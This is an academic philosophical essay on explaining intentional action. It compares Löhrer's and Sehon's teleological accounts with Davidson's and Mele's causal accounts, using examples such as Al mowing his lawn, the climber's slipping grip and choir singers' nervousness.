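The rules are stricter than the principles. Meeting her friends and drinking a coffee are both of some value to the woman, so principle R2 allows either as the goal of her walk, while rule I2 allows only the more valuable one.

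Löhrer finds a basis for this stronger demand in Leibniz's principle of the best, on which human beings always strive for what *appears* best to them and the will cannot aim at anything less. If that is true, then once we know which goal appeared best to the woman, we know which goal she had. Many philosophers have held that we *ought* to pursue the best. Franz Brentano told us to choose the best among the ends we can attain, and Davidson's principle of continence requires us to do what we judge best on all the relevant reasons. But people can fail to do what they ought, so we can't infer that the woman is pursuing the best goal just from knowing that she ought to.

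This gives value a larger role than it has in Davidson's theory. Löhrer grants that Davidson's explanations involve value in a weak sense. If the woman wants to meet her friends, she values meeting them, and if she believes that going to the café will achieve this, she values her walk as a means. But the same is true of her desire for coffee, so Davidson needs a cause to determine which desire was her reason. In Löhrer's strong sense, an explanation is value-based when the fact that the goal is the *best* one connects it with the action and distinguishes it from the other goals that would have justified the action.

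The argument from Leibniz has a gap, however, because his principle is about which action the woman will choose, while I2 is about which of the goals served by that action she acts for. She may choose the café because it offers both her friends and coffee, and nothing else she could do that afternoon offers as much. She would then be doing what seemed best, but not only for the sake of the best thing about it. So Löhrer also has to assume that people act for the most valuable of the goals their action serves, which is often a sensible guess but isn't Leibniz's principle.

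The role of value in the theory is also not entirely clear. Löhrer agrees with Sehon that an explanation is made true by the irreducible fact that the agent directed her behaviour at a certain end. On that view, we find out which end it was by ranking goals by value. But he also says that the best goal links the reason to the action, which suggests that the woman pursues the goal *because* it is the best. The two claims are compatible if directing one's behaviour at something just is responding to it as the best available. The second claim is much stronger and requires Leibniz's principle to be true, whereas someone who makes only the first could treat the principle as a useful rule of thumb.

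### Choosing among candidate goals

Suppose we see the woman leave home shortly before three, walk past two nearer cafés and go into the one where her friends meet. We know she is fond of them, likes coffee but has plenty at home, and doesn't care much about exercise. To apply the rules, we list the goals she might have had and rate each twice. The ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented.

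| Possible goal | How well the walk serves it (I1) | Its value to her (I2) |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting her friends | 9 | 8 |
| Getting a coffee | 4 | 4 |
| Getting some exercise | 5 | 2 |
| Becoming Pope | 0 | 1 |

Meeting her friends ranks first in both columns, so we conclude that this was her goal. We don't have to decide how much weight to give each column.

In other cases we do. Suppose she buys a lottery ticket on her way home. She might be doing it to get rich, or for the pleasure of daydreaming about being rich until the draw. Suppose we rate getting rich 1 for how well the ticket serves it and 9 for value, and daydreaming 9 and 3. Daydreaming scores higher if we add the two ratings (12 to 10) or multiply them (27 to 9), but getting rich scores higher if we count value double before adding (19 to 15).

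Neither Sehon nor Löhrer offers a formula for weighing the two rules. Löhrer says that an explanation is conclusive if it takes sufficient account of both. Sehon doubts that there is a single scale of rationality, because rationality includes the coherence of a person's beliefs and values, their correctness, and how well her behaviour fits what she values. So when the rules conflict, we have to judge which explanation presents the person as more reasonable overall, and interpreters may disagree.

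Part of the conflict over the lottery ticket may come from an ambiguity in I1. Löhrer takes the rule to mean that we should look for the goal for which the action is the best strategy. A ticket is a poor way of getting rich, but it may be the best way open to the woman. If so, it deserves a high rating, and getting rich is easily the best candidate for her goal. This fits what most people would say about lottery players, but it also makes grand goals too easy to attribute. If the café is the only place where a film director might notice her, then walking there is her best strategy for becoming a star, and she may value stardom more than an afternoon with her friends. To rule out stardom as her goal, we have to look at what else she does and thinks.

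### Sally's mistake

Löhrer describes a case in which the two rules seem to give the wrong result. Sally has written a philosophy paper that she must hand in immediately. She presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes the file. Pressing that key may be the most appropriate means of deleting the file, and deleting the file may be the most valuable thing she could achieve by pressing it in the circumstances. I1 and I2 would then imply that she pressed the key in order to delete her paper.

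Anyone who knows Sally will find this hard to believe. The paper mattered to her, and she is not an impulsive person. It is far more plausible that she thought the key would save the file and pressed it by mistake. Löhrer therefore adds two further principles, simplicity and conservativeness, on which we should prefer explanations that are simple and that fit what we already know about the agent. We should not treat behaviour as an action aimed at some goal if doing so would require us to revise our picture of the agent drastically, complicate the explanation a great deal, or regard her as much less rational overall.

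Sehon also has a principle of simplicity, which he thinks we use in both science and everyday life. Given two theories, it is unreasonable to believe the one that leaves significantly more mysteries unexplained. Bertrand Russell imagined that the universe came into existence five minutes ago, with everything in place as if it were old. This fits all our observations but leaves an enormous number of coincidences unexplained. If Sally wanted to destroy her paper, we would have a smaller mystery of the same kind, since nothing before the keystroke would have led us to expect her to want that.

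The added principles apply mainly to the theory of Sally's attitudes, which I1 and I2 take for granted. Once we accept that she believed the key would save the file, the two rules give the right answer, because saving the file is the goal that pressing the key best suits given her beliefs, and it is plainly more valuable to her than deletion. The example shows that the rules tell us little until we know a good deal about the person, not that they are wrong. An interpreter who had never met Sally might reasonably guess that she meant to delete her paper because she had lost patience with it.

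### What the agent would have done otherwise

A teleological explanation also has consequences for what the agent would have done in slightly different circumstances. Suppose that S did A in order to reach G. Löhrer takes it to follow that, other things being equal:

1. If some other action B had been the best means of reaching G, S would have done B in order to reach it.
2. If S had not had the goal G, S would not have done A.
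3. If S could have reached a more valuable goal H by doing A, S would have done A in order to reach H.

The first of these is why we expect the woman to go to the cinema if her friends are meeting there. Sehon uses such counterfactuals to separate actions from mere reactions. If someone tells an embarrassing story about him, he blushes, and this might happen to win him sympathy. But he would have blushed even if it had done him no good, so he did not blush in order to win sympathy.

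They also help us tell which of two goals an agent acted for. According to Stoutland, Sehon would ask whether she would still have acted as she did if her action had served one goal but harmed the other. Perhaps the woman would have gone to meet her friends even at a café with undrinkable coffee, but would have stayed at home if the coffee had been good and her friends had been busy. That would be good evidence that she went to see her friends.

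The second counterfactual depends heavily on other things being equal. Had the woman not wanted to see her friends that day, she might have gone for the coffee, even though that wasn't her actual reason. A review of Sehon's 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a related example, in which Joe turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even with his wife out, that suggests he wanted to scare the cat, but he may still have done it to annoy his wife, who was in fact at home. Sehon holds that such counterfactuals are true because of facts about what the agent directed his behaviour at. The reviewer doubts this, because what Joe would have done in his wife's absence seems to depend on all the reasons he had. At the least, no single counterfactual can settle what someone's goal was, so we need to consider several together.

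The third counterfactual is specific to the value-based theory, and it seems too strong. If the café had been collecting signatures for a cause that the woman cares about more than an afternoon with her friends, she might have gone there to sign. But she might equally have gone both to sign and to meet her friends. Someone who acts for a goal need not give it up when a better one is available. Causalists may see all three counterfactuals as signs that the goal explanation is causal.

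### Whose values count

Under I2, we look for the most valuable goal, but people disagree about what is valuable. Löhrer says that the interpreter judges by her own values, but his counterfactuals about his own trip to the café refer to the goal that he, as the agent, would have rated most valuable. Leibniz's principle is likewise about what appears best to the agent. Stout, who ties action to what is objectively rational, gives the agent's own view a smaller role.

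Sehon's example of Jake illustrates the difference. Jake owns a factory and decides not to install equipment that would stop it polluting the local river. He knows that the pollution will ruin poor fishing families downstream, but he doesn't care about them and wants to increase his already substantial profits. Suppose his decision also spares his neighbours some noisy building work. If we ranked his possible goals by their true value, we might conclude that he acted out of consideration for his neighbours. Anyone who knows Jake would find this ridiculous. To identify his actual goal, we have to rank the possible goals as he does.

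But an agent may value something other than what he would *say* is best. In *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck writes a letter revealing where Jim, a runaway slave, can be found, then tears it up. The people who brought Huck up taught him that helping a slave to escape is a sin, so he expects to go to hell for this. By his own stated values he makes the worse choice, yet we easily see that he does it to protect Jim. Sehon thinks Huck knows on some level that what he has learned is wrong, and acts on feeling instead of conscious judgement. So an agent's perspective has to include what he cares about as well as what he would defend in an argument.

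The interpreter's own values still limit what values she can attribute to others. If we could credit anything with any values, we could treat a rock as an agent whose only desire is to obey the laws of physics, and who always succeeds. Sehon replies that it is unclear why obeying them would be of value to a rock, or to anything else, and that an agent needs a complex set of goals. His first point relies on his own sense of what could be worth wanting. This seems unavoidable, since we have nowhere else to start in understanding someone. But an interpreter with a narrow view of what is worth wanting will misunderstand people whose lives are very different from hers.

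Sehon also uses true value to judge how rational the agent is overall. He thinks Jake's indifference to the families is a mistake that makes him somewhat less rational than he could be. This judgment is separate from the question of what Jake's goal was, so someone who thinks there is no true value, or that selfishness is perfectly rational, could reject this part of Sehon's view and still use I2 to explain what Jake did.

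### Values that cannot be compared

I2 assumes that we can rank the goals an action might serve. But some philosophers think that certain values are incomparable, so that neither of two goals is better and they are not equally good either. *Beyond Rationalism* sets out the general worry that people facing such options could say only that they saw no reason to prefer either and took one, so their own choices would be a mystery to them. For Löhrer the difficulty is more specific, because I2 has no answer if no goal is the most valuable.

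Löhrer accepts that we may be unable to say whether it is more valuable for someone to go to a concert or to repair a washing machine. But under I2 we need only compare goals that the same behaviour could serve, and it is hard to imagine behaviour that would serve both of these. If we see someone take the back off the washing machine, we don't need to know whether repairing it is more valuable than going to a concert.

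The reply works for his example and makes the problem much smaller, but it doesn't remove it, because one piece of behaviour can easily serve two very different goals. Suppose a man takes a train to a city where an orchestra he loves is playing and where an old uncle is ill. He has time for only one visit. The journey would serve either goal, and music and family loyalty are as hard to compare as concerts and washing machines. We can find out why he went by seeing where he goes from the station, or by asking whether he would have travelled if the concert had been cancelled. A teleologist such as Sehon can use both methods. But neither requires us to rank the concert and the uncle by value, so in a case like this we don't identify the man's goal by its value.

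## Which of several reasons the agent acted on

In an example from Alfred Mele, which Löhrer quotes, Al has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning. He wants to get it done this week, and this morning suits his schedule. He would also like to repay his neighbour for recently waking him by starting her mower at dawn. Mele stipulates that Al mows for only one of these reasons. Suppose it is convenience.

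Al mowed his lawn, wanted to repay his neighbour, and thought mowing would do it. Davidson asked what we would have to add to these facts before we could say that he mowed it *because* he wanted to repay her. He answered that the desire and belief must have caused the mowing. Davidson's challenge is to give an equally good answer that does not mention causes.

### The causalist's answer

For a causalist, Al's wish to finish the job at a convenient time caused the mowing, and his wish for revenge did not. Fritts sets out the argument for this answer in roughly three steps:

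1. Someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason.
2. So to explain an action by a reason, we must do more than show that the reason speaks for the action.
3. The best candidate for what we must add is that the reason caused the action.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation. Most of the critics discussed below accept its first two steps but propose an explanation other than a cause.

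Kietzmann points out that much depends on the third step. Davidson holds that whenever a reason explains an action, some event associated with that reason, such as the agent's coming to believe something, caused the action. According to Kietzmann, our only ground for believing that there is always such an event would be that the causal answer to the challenge is the best one.

### How we find out the reason, and what makes it the reason

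Suppose Al's wife wonders why he is mowing. To find out his reason, she can ask him, consider whether he bears grudges, or see whether he also mows on mornings when he is busy. But we can also ask what *makes* convenience his reason, whether or not anyone finds out. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, distinguishes these questions as an epistemic and a metaphysical version of Davidson's challenge.

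On the causal theory, Al's reason is whichever one caused him to mow, but this does not help his wife, because she cannot observe the cause. She would not look for causes under Davidson's principle of charity either, but would only choose the reason that makes Al most reasonable. Kietzmann quotes Geert Keil's complaint that Davidson simply calls this reason the cause, following the rule of thumb "best reason = strongest cause". Kietzmann therefore compares causation to a wheel in a machine that turns without moving anything else, an image he takes from Wittgenstein.

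But we can often tell two things apart without knowing what makes them different. Queloz reports William Child's example of the garden warbler and the blackcap, whose songs we can distinguish by their pitch and by how sustained they are. Neither test mentions causes, but a song is a garden warbler's because a garden warbler produced it. Similarly, convenience could be Al's reason because it caused him to act, even if his wife identifies it from his character and his diary. Queloz replies that Child shows only that the difference *could* be causal, whereas Davidson needs it to be causal. This seems right, but Child's example still shows that we can't infer what makes something a reason from how we identify it.

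Löhrer also objects to Davidson's version of the theory. On Davidson's view, strict laws mention only physical events, and we can know that a mental event is identical with some physical event without knowing which one. Löhrer concludes that the theory guarantees only that some physical cause corresponds to Al's reason, and does not establish whether that reason was convenience or revenge.

The objection is correct about how we find out Al's reason, but causalists can agree. Mele, for one, accepts that we may never learn why someone acted. The objection is weaker against the causalist's account of what makes convenience Al's reason. Suppose that Al's noticing his free morning was one brain event and his remembering the neighbour's mower was another. The noticing could then have caused the mowing while the remembering did not, even if no scientist could ever tell which brain event was which.

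This defence assumes that Al's two reasons correspond to different physical events, and Davidson may not be entitled to assume it. Queloz quotes a later remark of his that beliefs and intentions are not "little entities lodged in the brain". On Davidson's later view, a change in someone's attitudes is a change in the whole person. If a single change in Al corresponded to both thoughts, the fact that it caused the mowing would not show which reason he acted on. *A cause for concern* reaches the related conclusion that the only stable version of Davidson's anomalous monism is unfit to explain how reasons connect with actions. But this is a problem for Davidson's view of mind and body, and other causalists can hold that different neural states realise the two reasons.

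### A stalemate between two kinds of fact

Löhrer and Sehon argue, in a 2016 article that Löhrer summarises, that the challenge gives causalists no advantage. Causalists say convenience was Al's reason because it caused him to mow, while teleologists say it was his reason because he directed his mowing at getting the job done when it suited him. Either fact would distinguish convenience from revenge. Unless there is independent evidence for one kind of fact over the other, neither side can use the challenge against its opponent without assuming what it needs to prove. Löhrer and Sehon want both sides held to the same standard, so if the challenge is a problem for teleologists, it is equally a problem for causalists.

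Causalists may object that saying Al directed his mowing at convenience seems only to restate that he mowed for the sake of convenience. Causation, by contrast, is a relation we already know from fires and falling stones. But causalists also have to say that the reason caused the action "in the right way", and nobody has yet explained this phrase to general satisfaction without relying on the idea of acting intentionally. So the causalist's answer also relies in part on the notion it is meant to explain.

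Causalism is simpler in one respect: it needs only one basic kind of explanation for both actions and other events, while teleologists add a kind that applies to almost nothing except actions. Löhrer accepts that this would favour causalism if we could reduce teleological explanations to causal ones, but he thinks the reductions fail and concludes that we need both kinds. He and Sehon therefore seem to be right that Davidson's challenge does not settle the dispute by itself. But an inference to the best explanation should take all the relevant evidence into account, and causalists can offer more, such as Capraru's argument from how regularly people do what they have reason to do.

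### An intention that accompanies the action

Carl Ginet answers Davidson's challenge without appealing to irreducible facts about purposes. On his account, Al mows for the sake of convenience if, while mowing, he intends this very mowing to satisfy his desire to mow the lawn at a convenient time. The intention accompanies the mowing and refers to it, but neither the intention nor the desire has to cause the mowing. Capraru, himself a causalist, thinks Ginet's account lets opponents of the causal theory meet the challenge rather easily.

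Perhaps an agent can intend an action to serve a purpose without acting for that purpose. Suppose Al is mowing for convenience when he sees his neighbour's curtains move and thinks, with pleasure, that the noise will serve her right. We might say that he now intends his mowing to repay her as well. But suppose this makes no difference to what he does. He does not mow for longer or go nearer to her window, and he would not do either if he thought she was still asleep. He then seems to welcome the revenge but not to be mowing for it.

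Ginet could reply that, in this case, Al only hopes to annoy her and does not intend to. This is plausible, but Ginet then has to explain how an intention differs from a hope. The obvious answer is that an intention guides what someone does. If guiding is a way of causing, Ginet has readmitted causes, and if it isn't, he seems to need something like Wilson's basic notion of directing one's behaviour at a goal. So the accompanying intention may well identify the reason, but it is doubtful that it can do so without one of the theories Ginet wants to avoid.

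### What the agent knows, and what fits her life

Kietzmann finds two complementary answers in older work. One comes from Anscombe, who held that people know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without having to observe themselves or infer it. She called this practical knowledge. On this proposal, Al's reason for mowing is the one that is part of his practical knowledge. Kietzmann adds that Al need not have thought it through beforehand, since people also act for reasons on the spur of the moment.

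Anscombe called practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". According to Kietzmann, she meant mainly that this knowledge gives an action its form, making it the kind of action it is. For example, the movements of someone pushing a mower count as mowing for convenience partly because he understands them that way. On this reading, Anscombe was conceding less to Davidson than her phrase suggests.

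Davidson's well-known counterexample to practical knowledge is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Kietzmann replies that what people know practically is what they are *in the process* of doing, and someone can be in the process of making ten copies while the first attempts fail. Only cases that allow a single attempt would cause trouble, and he thinks these are marginal. As far as the challenge is concerned, one can also reply more simply that even if the man doesn't know he is making ten copies, he knows why he is pressing so hard.

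Self-deception is a greater difficulty for Anscombe's proposal. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He sincerely thinks he is doing it to help her, but his real motive is to appear generous to himself and others. Anscombe's proposal wrongly implies that he acted to help her, because that is the reason he takes himself to be acting on. Davidson can say that Adrian's mind is divided, and that the desire to appear generous caused the gift while the desire to help only made it look reasonable.

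Kietzmann therefore turns to von Wright's later work. Von Wright held that the effective reason is the one in whose light we understand the action. We normally accept what the agent tells us, but we may contradict him if another reason better fits his character and the rest of his life. If Adrian never gives anything without an audience, for instance, we have grounds for doubting his account. Ideally he comes to agree with us. Von Wright thought that an agent who changes his mind in this way is arranging facts he already knew into a new picture of himself, not discovering a hidden cause.

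Queloz describes a similar example that Wittgenstein had given in a lecture. Wittgenstein imagined walking along a river with his student James Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor says that he was pointing at something. If there was a church steeple in view, and Taylor is truthful and has never been unfriendly, we believe him. But if he had often done such things to people who resembled his father, we might suspect an unconscious hatred. Queloz argues that a reason could be the one an agent acted on because of its prominent place in this pattern of thought and behaviour, rather than its place in a chain of causes.

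The main objection is that an explanation should be true because of what happened, not because people agree on it. It seems that looking generous was Adrian's reason for giving the money even before he admitted it, and would have been even if he never had. Von Wright replied that neural events explain why Adrian's hand moved, while reasons explain why he gave the money, and that we have to identify the act and its reasons before we can look for the corresponding neural events. He concluded that a causal connection in the nervous system cannot make the reason explanation true. This does not follow, because doctors had to recognise malaria by its fevers before anyone could look for the parasite, but the parasite is still what makes a fever malaria. Von Wright's account is therefore more convincing as a description of how we find out people's reasons than of what makes them their reasons.

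### What the agent would have done

Fritts defends the view that our reasons for acting are larger activities we are engaged in. For example, someone cracks eggs because she is making omelettes. Fritts presents this as practical reasoning that ends in an action. The first premise is the activity of making omelettes, the second is the fact that cracking eggs is part of that activity, and the conclusion is the cracking of the eggs itself. She thinks the larger activity explains the smaller action by showing its place in this structure, much as the shapes of a square peg and a round hole explain why the peg will not fit.

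A woman buying eggs may be engaged in several activities that require them, such as making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt and writing a philosophy paper that calls for an experiment with eggs. Each is a candidate reason for the purchase. But if she could do the experiment at any time in her career, the paper may not be why she is buying eggs today. Fritts says that her actual reason is the activity that the purchase is really part of. Sehon would say that which activity this is depends on an irreducible fact about her goal, but Fritts relies on facts about how she would behave in other circumstances. If she is buying the eggs for omelettes, she might put them back on hearing that her partner no longer wants any, and if asked about her experiment, she might say that she really must get round to it.

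Fritts considers a case that seems to refute her view. She goes to an egg stand because she is attracted to the person who runs it. She is also planning omelettes for dinner, and mistakenly believes this is why she is going. If she had known the stallholder would be away, she would have gone anyway, for the omelettes. So her going does not appear to depend on the attraction, although the attraction is her reason.

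She replies that the example changes too much. The omelettes played no part in her actual decision, so to find out whether her visit depended on the attraction, we should imagine the stallholder absent and everything else unchanged, including the fact that the omelettes were not moving her to go. In that case she would have stayed at home. This preserves the dependence but makes the test circular. To decide which situation to imagine, we must already know that the omelettes were only a candidate reason, and we were supposed to learn that from the counterfactuals.

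Capraru offers an example that the reply does not cover. Every Thursday a supermarket sells avocados at a discount, and he goes there to buy some. He is also running out of yogurt, which would have been a good enough reason to go, but the avocados come to mind first and he never thinks about the yogurt. If the discount had been cancelled, he would have looked at his checklist, as he always does when unsure whether to go shopping. The list would have reminded him of the yogurt, and he would have gone. Nothing about him has to be different for the yogurt to become his reason, because he normally checks the list when he gets such news. The example seems to be a counterexample to any account on which an action must depend on the agent's actual reason. Fritts could still appeal to a larger set of counterfactuals, such as whether Capraru would go straight to the avocados, but she would then have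 to say which ones matter.

Sarah Paul has raised a different objection, which Fritts discusses. Even if we knew everything that the egg buyer would do in other circumstances, we could still ask why she would do those things, and Paul suspects that the answer is causal. Fritts replies that the leading accounts of counterfactuals, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, do not use causal laws to explain why counterfactuals are true. They say that "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the possible situation closest to ours in which A holds. Although this tells us what it means for the egg buyer to be someone who would put the eggs back, it doesn't tell us what about her would make her do so, and Paul's question still needs an answer.

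These difficulties don't necessarily help causalists. Some of them explain causation by counterfactuals, saying roughly that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so they too must deal with backup causes. Someone who explains causation this way might also say that Fritts's account is really a causal one. Fritts answers that Davidson and his followers usually think of a cause as something that *produces* its effect, and that she doesn't need that idea.

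### The reason that makes most sense

Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro deny that we need anything beyond a reason's making sense of an action to identify it as the agent's reason. Capraru reports Tanney's view that we explain someone's behaviour by helping a puzzled observer to see it in a new light. In *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, D'Oro (2019) applies this view to a trip of her own. She accepted an invitation to a conference in Dublin on the nature of philosophy, a subject she cares about, and she had always wanted to see Dublin. When she returned, her partner, who had stayed in Stoke-on-Trent to do the school run, asked whether she had had a nice holiday. D'Oro thinks he was wondering which reason made most sense of her going, given what he knew about her. Once he has settled that, he knows her real reason and needs no further fact about causes.

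She gives another example in which Maria cycles to work. Maria might do this to lose weight or to protect the environment, but she belongs to the Green Party, recycles diligently and switches off her appliances at night, so protecting the environment is the better explanation. If Maria also wanted to lose weight, we could ask whether she would still cycle if she were naturally thin. Mark could similarly ask whether D'Oro would have gone to a conference at an airport hotel in Milan.

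D'Oro admits that the question of which reason an agent acted on sometimes has no answer. She argues that bringing in a cause at that point is like settling a tied tennis set with a game of football, because causes belong to a different kind of inquiry. On her view, reasons present an action as the rational thing to do and do not describe what went on in someone's mind. The comparison is not quite fair, because a tied set has no winner yet, whereas Mele's Al has already acted for one of his reasons and not the other.

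Mele objects that D'Oro treats real people like characters in novels. If the text of *Madame Bovary* leaves a motive open, there is no further fact about what the motive was, but with real people there seems to be such a fact even if nobody can discover it. D'Oro gives her imaginary causalist an example about Admiral Nelson, who appeared on deck at Trafalgar in full uniform and medals and was shot. He may have wanted a glorious death, or wanted to escape the scandal over his mistress, or he may just have been reckless. The causalist then supposes that Nelson had briefly lost his memory and thought he was going for a stroll in the park, that he told nobody, and that no evidence survives.

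D'Oro replies that Nelson, unlike a fictional admiral, had real thoughts, but that they are irrelevant to which explanation is correct. She accepts that there may be no definite fact about why someone acted. Her position is consistent, but the example counts heavily against it. If Nelson thought he was in a park, he did not go on deck in search of glory, however well that explanation fits his career. A biographer who said he did would be wrong about Nelson, though the lack of evidence would excuse the mistake.

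Capraru adds that on this view motives seem to become relative to the interpreter. Al's wife, who knows his schedule, may find that convenience makes most sense of his mowing. His neighbour, who doesn't know it and thinks him petty, may find that revenge does. If his having a reason is just a matter of its making sense to someone, neither is wrong. But we judge people by their motives, and the law treats a killing for money differently from one in a fit of passion. Someone's guilt would then depend on who is interpreting him, which seems unjust.

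D'Oro could answer that the correct interpretation is the one that makes most sense given *all* the facts about Al, which would make his neighbour wrong. But if these facts include what went on in Al's mind when he decided to mow, D'Oro gives up her claim that such processes are irrelevant. If they don't, two well-informed interpreters may still disagree, and nothing would settle who is right. Davidson relies on interpretation too, but a causalist can say that the interpreters are trying to discover something independent of them. Sehon can say the same, since he thinks there is a fact about what Al directed his behaviour at.

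### Two goals that are equally good

The hardest case for Löhrer's value-based account is an exact tie. Suppose Al values a convenient morning's work and revenge on his neighbour equally, and mowing now serves both goals equally well. Suppose too that the two explanations of his mowing are equally simple and fit equally well with what we know of him, but that he is acting for only one of the goals. Neither goal is then the most valuable, so Löhrer's method does not identify the one he is acting for.

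Löhrer replies that such cases must be extremely rare. Further details of the situation, or facts about what Al would have done in a different one, will normally show which goal he had. For example, if he would have put off mowing had his neighbour been away, it is more likely that he mowed for revenge. If the evidence doesn't settle which goal he had, Löhrer says, the causalist is no better off than the teleologist. She cannot read Al's mind or watch a causal chain run from his brain states to the mower, so she has to use the same evidence.

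That is a good answer to the question of how we find out Al's reason. A causalist might one day hope to learn something from recordings of Al's brain, but to know which brain activity went with which reason, she would first have to rely on ordinary evidence about what he wants.

The reply leaves unexplained what makes one of the tied goals Al's reason. A causalist can explain this, since only one of the two desires may have caused the mowing. Löhrer can explain it too if he appeals to the fact that Al directed his mowing at one of the goals. But then that fact makes the goal Al's reason, and the goal's value is only evidence for it. If instead a goal is the agent's reason because it is the best, as Löhrer's stronger statements suggest, then neither goal is Al's reason, which contradicts the description of the case. The tie therefore does not refute the teleological theory, but it does suggest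 that values only help us identify an agent's goal and do not determine which goal it is.

### Can both sides be right?

Queloz proposes that followers of Wittgenstein and of Davidson could agree that reasons are not causes but that reason explanations are causal. On this proposal, reasons are not causes because an agent's reason is *what* she believes or wants, not her state of believing or wanting it. Queloz argues that reason explanations are causal because we give someone's reason to explain why something happened, and only causal explanations can do that. Some philosophers deny that reason explanations explain why something happened, but Queloz thinks they then need to say what such explanations do explain.

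To combine the two claims, he distinguishes a narrow from a wide sense of "causal explanation". In the narrow sense, we must name more or less directly the event that caused the outcome, as when we say that the ice melted because the temperature rose. In the wide sense, we need only mention a feature that helps explain why the cause had its effect. In this sense, we can say that a glass broke because it was fragile, although a blow caused it to break. Similarly, the fact that Al wanted to mow at a convenient time can explain why noticing his free morning caused him to fetch the mower.

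The compromise is unlikely to satisfy Sehon or D'Oro, who deny that reason explanations are causal. It also does not answer Davidson's challenge, and Queloz does not offer it as an answer. A broken glass may have been both fragile and blue, but we say that it broke because it was fragile, since its colour had nothing to do with the breaking. Al wanted both a convenient morning and revenge, and we still have to say why his wish for convenience is like the glass's fragility and his wish for revenge is like its colour. A causalist will say that only the wish for convenience contributed to what happened.

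More recent causalist work has also moved away from the idea that reasons are mental states. In the conference paper *Actions, Normative Reasons, and Causes*, Myers (2025) takes normative reasons to be facts and argues that they play the main role in causal explanations of some of our beliefs about what we ought to do, and so of some of our actions. A causalist could then explain Al's mowing by the fact that his morning was free, and not just by his belief that it was. But it is also a fact that his neighbour woke him at dawn, so the causalist would still have to explain why one fact led him to mow and the other did not.

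## When beliefs and desires cause the right result by the wrong route

The best-known difficulty for the causal theory comes from Davidson himself, in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". A climber holding a man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and she knows that loosening her hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens. Davidson says, in a passage quoted in *On deviant causal chains* (2009), that it may be that she never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

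Without the qualification "in the right way", the causal account of "in order to" implies that the climber let go in order to be rid of the man's weight, when in fact her hands slipped. She wanted to be rid of the weight and believed that loosening her hold would achieve this. That desire and belief caused her hold to loosen, and they are exactly what would have made letting go reasonable. A causalist could object that the account requires her desire and belief to make her *do* something, and that slipping is not doing anything, but this objection relies on the notion of doing something, which the causal theory was supposed to explain.

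Philosophers call such a case a deviant causal chain. It shows that the causal conditions are not sufficient for acting for a reason, though they may still be necessary. Replacing the belief and desire with an intention does not help. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the climber could lose control of her hands just after forming the intention to let go. In a similar example from Mele, a philosopher intends to distract his commentator by knocking over a glass of water, and the intention makes him so nervous that his hand twitches and knocks it over.

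### Before and after the movement

Davidson also used an example from Daniel Bennett. A man tries to shoot someone and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead and his desire led to the death, but he did not kill the victim intentionally.

Unlike the climber, the gunman did something intentionally: he pulled the trigger and shot at the victim. Keil calls the climber's case basic deviance, because the causal chain goes wrong between her state of mind and the movement of her hands. In nonbasic deviance, such as the gunman's, it goes wrong between the movement and its further effects. Nonbasic deviance can also happen inside the agent's body. Ralf Stoecker imagines someone who injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea, but is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures the nausea.

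We might deal with nonbasic deviance by requiring that the result come about as the agent planned. Keil objects that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and that plans leave most details open. In an example from Ginet, a footballer shoots, the goalkeeper's touch deflects the ball slightly, and it still goes in. The footballer scored intentionally, although he had not planned on the touch. Christoph Lumer suggests asking whether the agent would have acted in the same way if he had known what would happen. The footballer would have, but a determined killer might also have fired if he had known that the pigs would kill his victim, so the test does not clearly give the right answer about the gunman.

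Keil himself thinks we can identify deviance only afterwards, when the agent can say "I didn't mean to do it like that". The chain deviates from the course of events that would have matched the intention as the agent now specifies it. Keil thinks this is a problem for the causal theory, because nothing the gunman says afterwards can be among the causes of his shot. But Keil also holds that the gunman's prior dispositions settled what the gunman would have said if someone had asked him about the pigs. If so, a standard for deviance existed before he fired, and a causalist can appeal to it, but only by looking beyond the belief and desire that moved his finger.

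In the example with the pigs, the gunman clearly acted. The climber's case is a more serious problem for a theory of what action is, and causalists have designed most of their revisions to address it.

### Mele's agents and the nervous singer

Goldman proposed in 1970 that beliefs and desires cause actions in a characteristic way, which neurophysiologists would have to describe. Keil replies that neurophysiologists could not look for it until someone had told them which movements were intentional. He adds that the climber's nerves may be working properly.

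Myles Brand required the intention to start the bodily process directly, with no other event in between. This excludes the climber, because her nervousness comes between her thought and the loosening of her grip. Mele similarly relies on intentions to do something right away. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, reports Sehon's objection that nervousness is also a physical state. If we describe the climber's slip as a series of events in the nervous system, it has no more of a gap than an ordinary action does. Causalists therefore have to say which events between an intention and a movement belong to acting.

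Mele's answer is a story about imaginary creatures, the Promethean agents, in whom these events follow a fixed order:

1. The agent forms an intention to do something immediately.
2. This sends a signal to her motor cortex, specifying the kind of action.
3. The motor cortex converts the signal into instructions to particular muscles.
4. The muscles move.

Nervousness contains no information about which muscles to move, so it cannot produce the instructions for moving them, and any interference with the process that produces them shuts down the whole motor system. A Promethean climber therefore either lets go intentionally or does not let go at all. Mele also argues that agents whose nervousness strikes later, even after their fingers have started to move, do not perform the action of dropping their partner.

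He admits that he has stipulated how these creatures work, and he leaves open whether human beings are like them. If the story is coherent, there could be agents for whom the causal conditions are sufficient. But we also say that human beings do things in order to reach goals, so causalists still need to explain what distinguishes a human climber's slip from her letting go.

Wilson pointed out that nervousness does not always prevent people from acting. Löhrer gives the example of choir singers who need the tension of a concert to stay in tune. Their intention to sing well makes them nervous, and the nervousness helps them sing well. They still sing in tune intentionally, so Löhrer concludes that Mele's account of action is too narrow.

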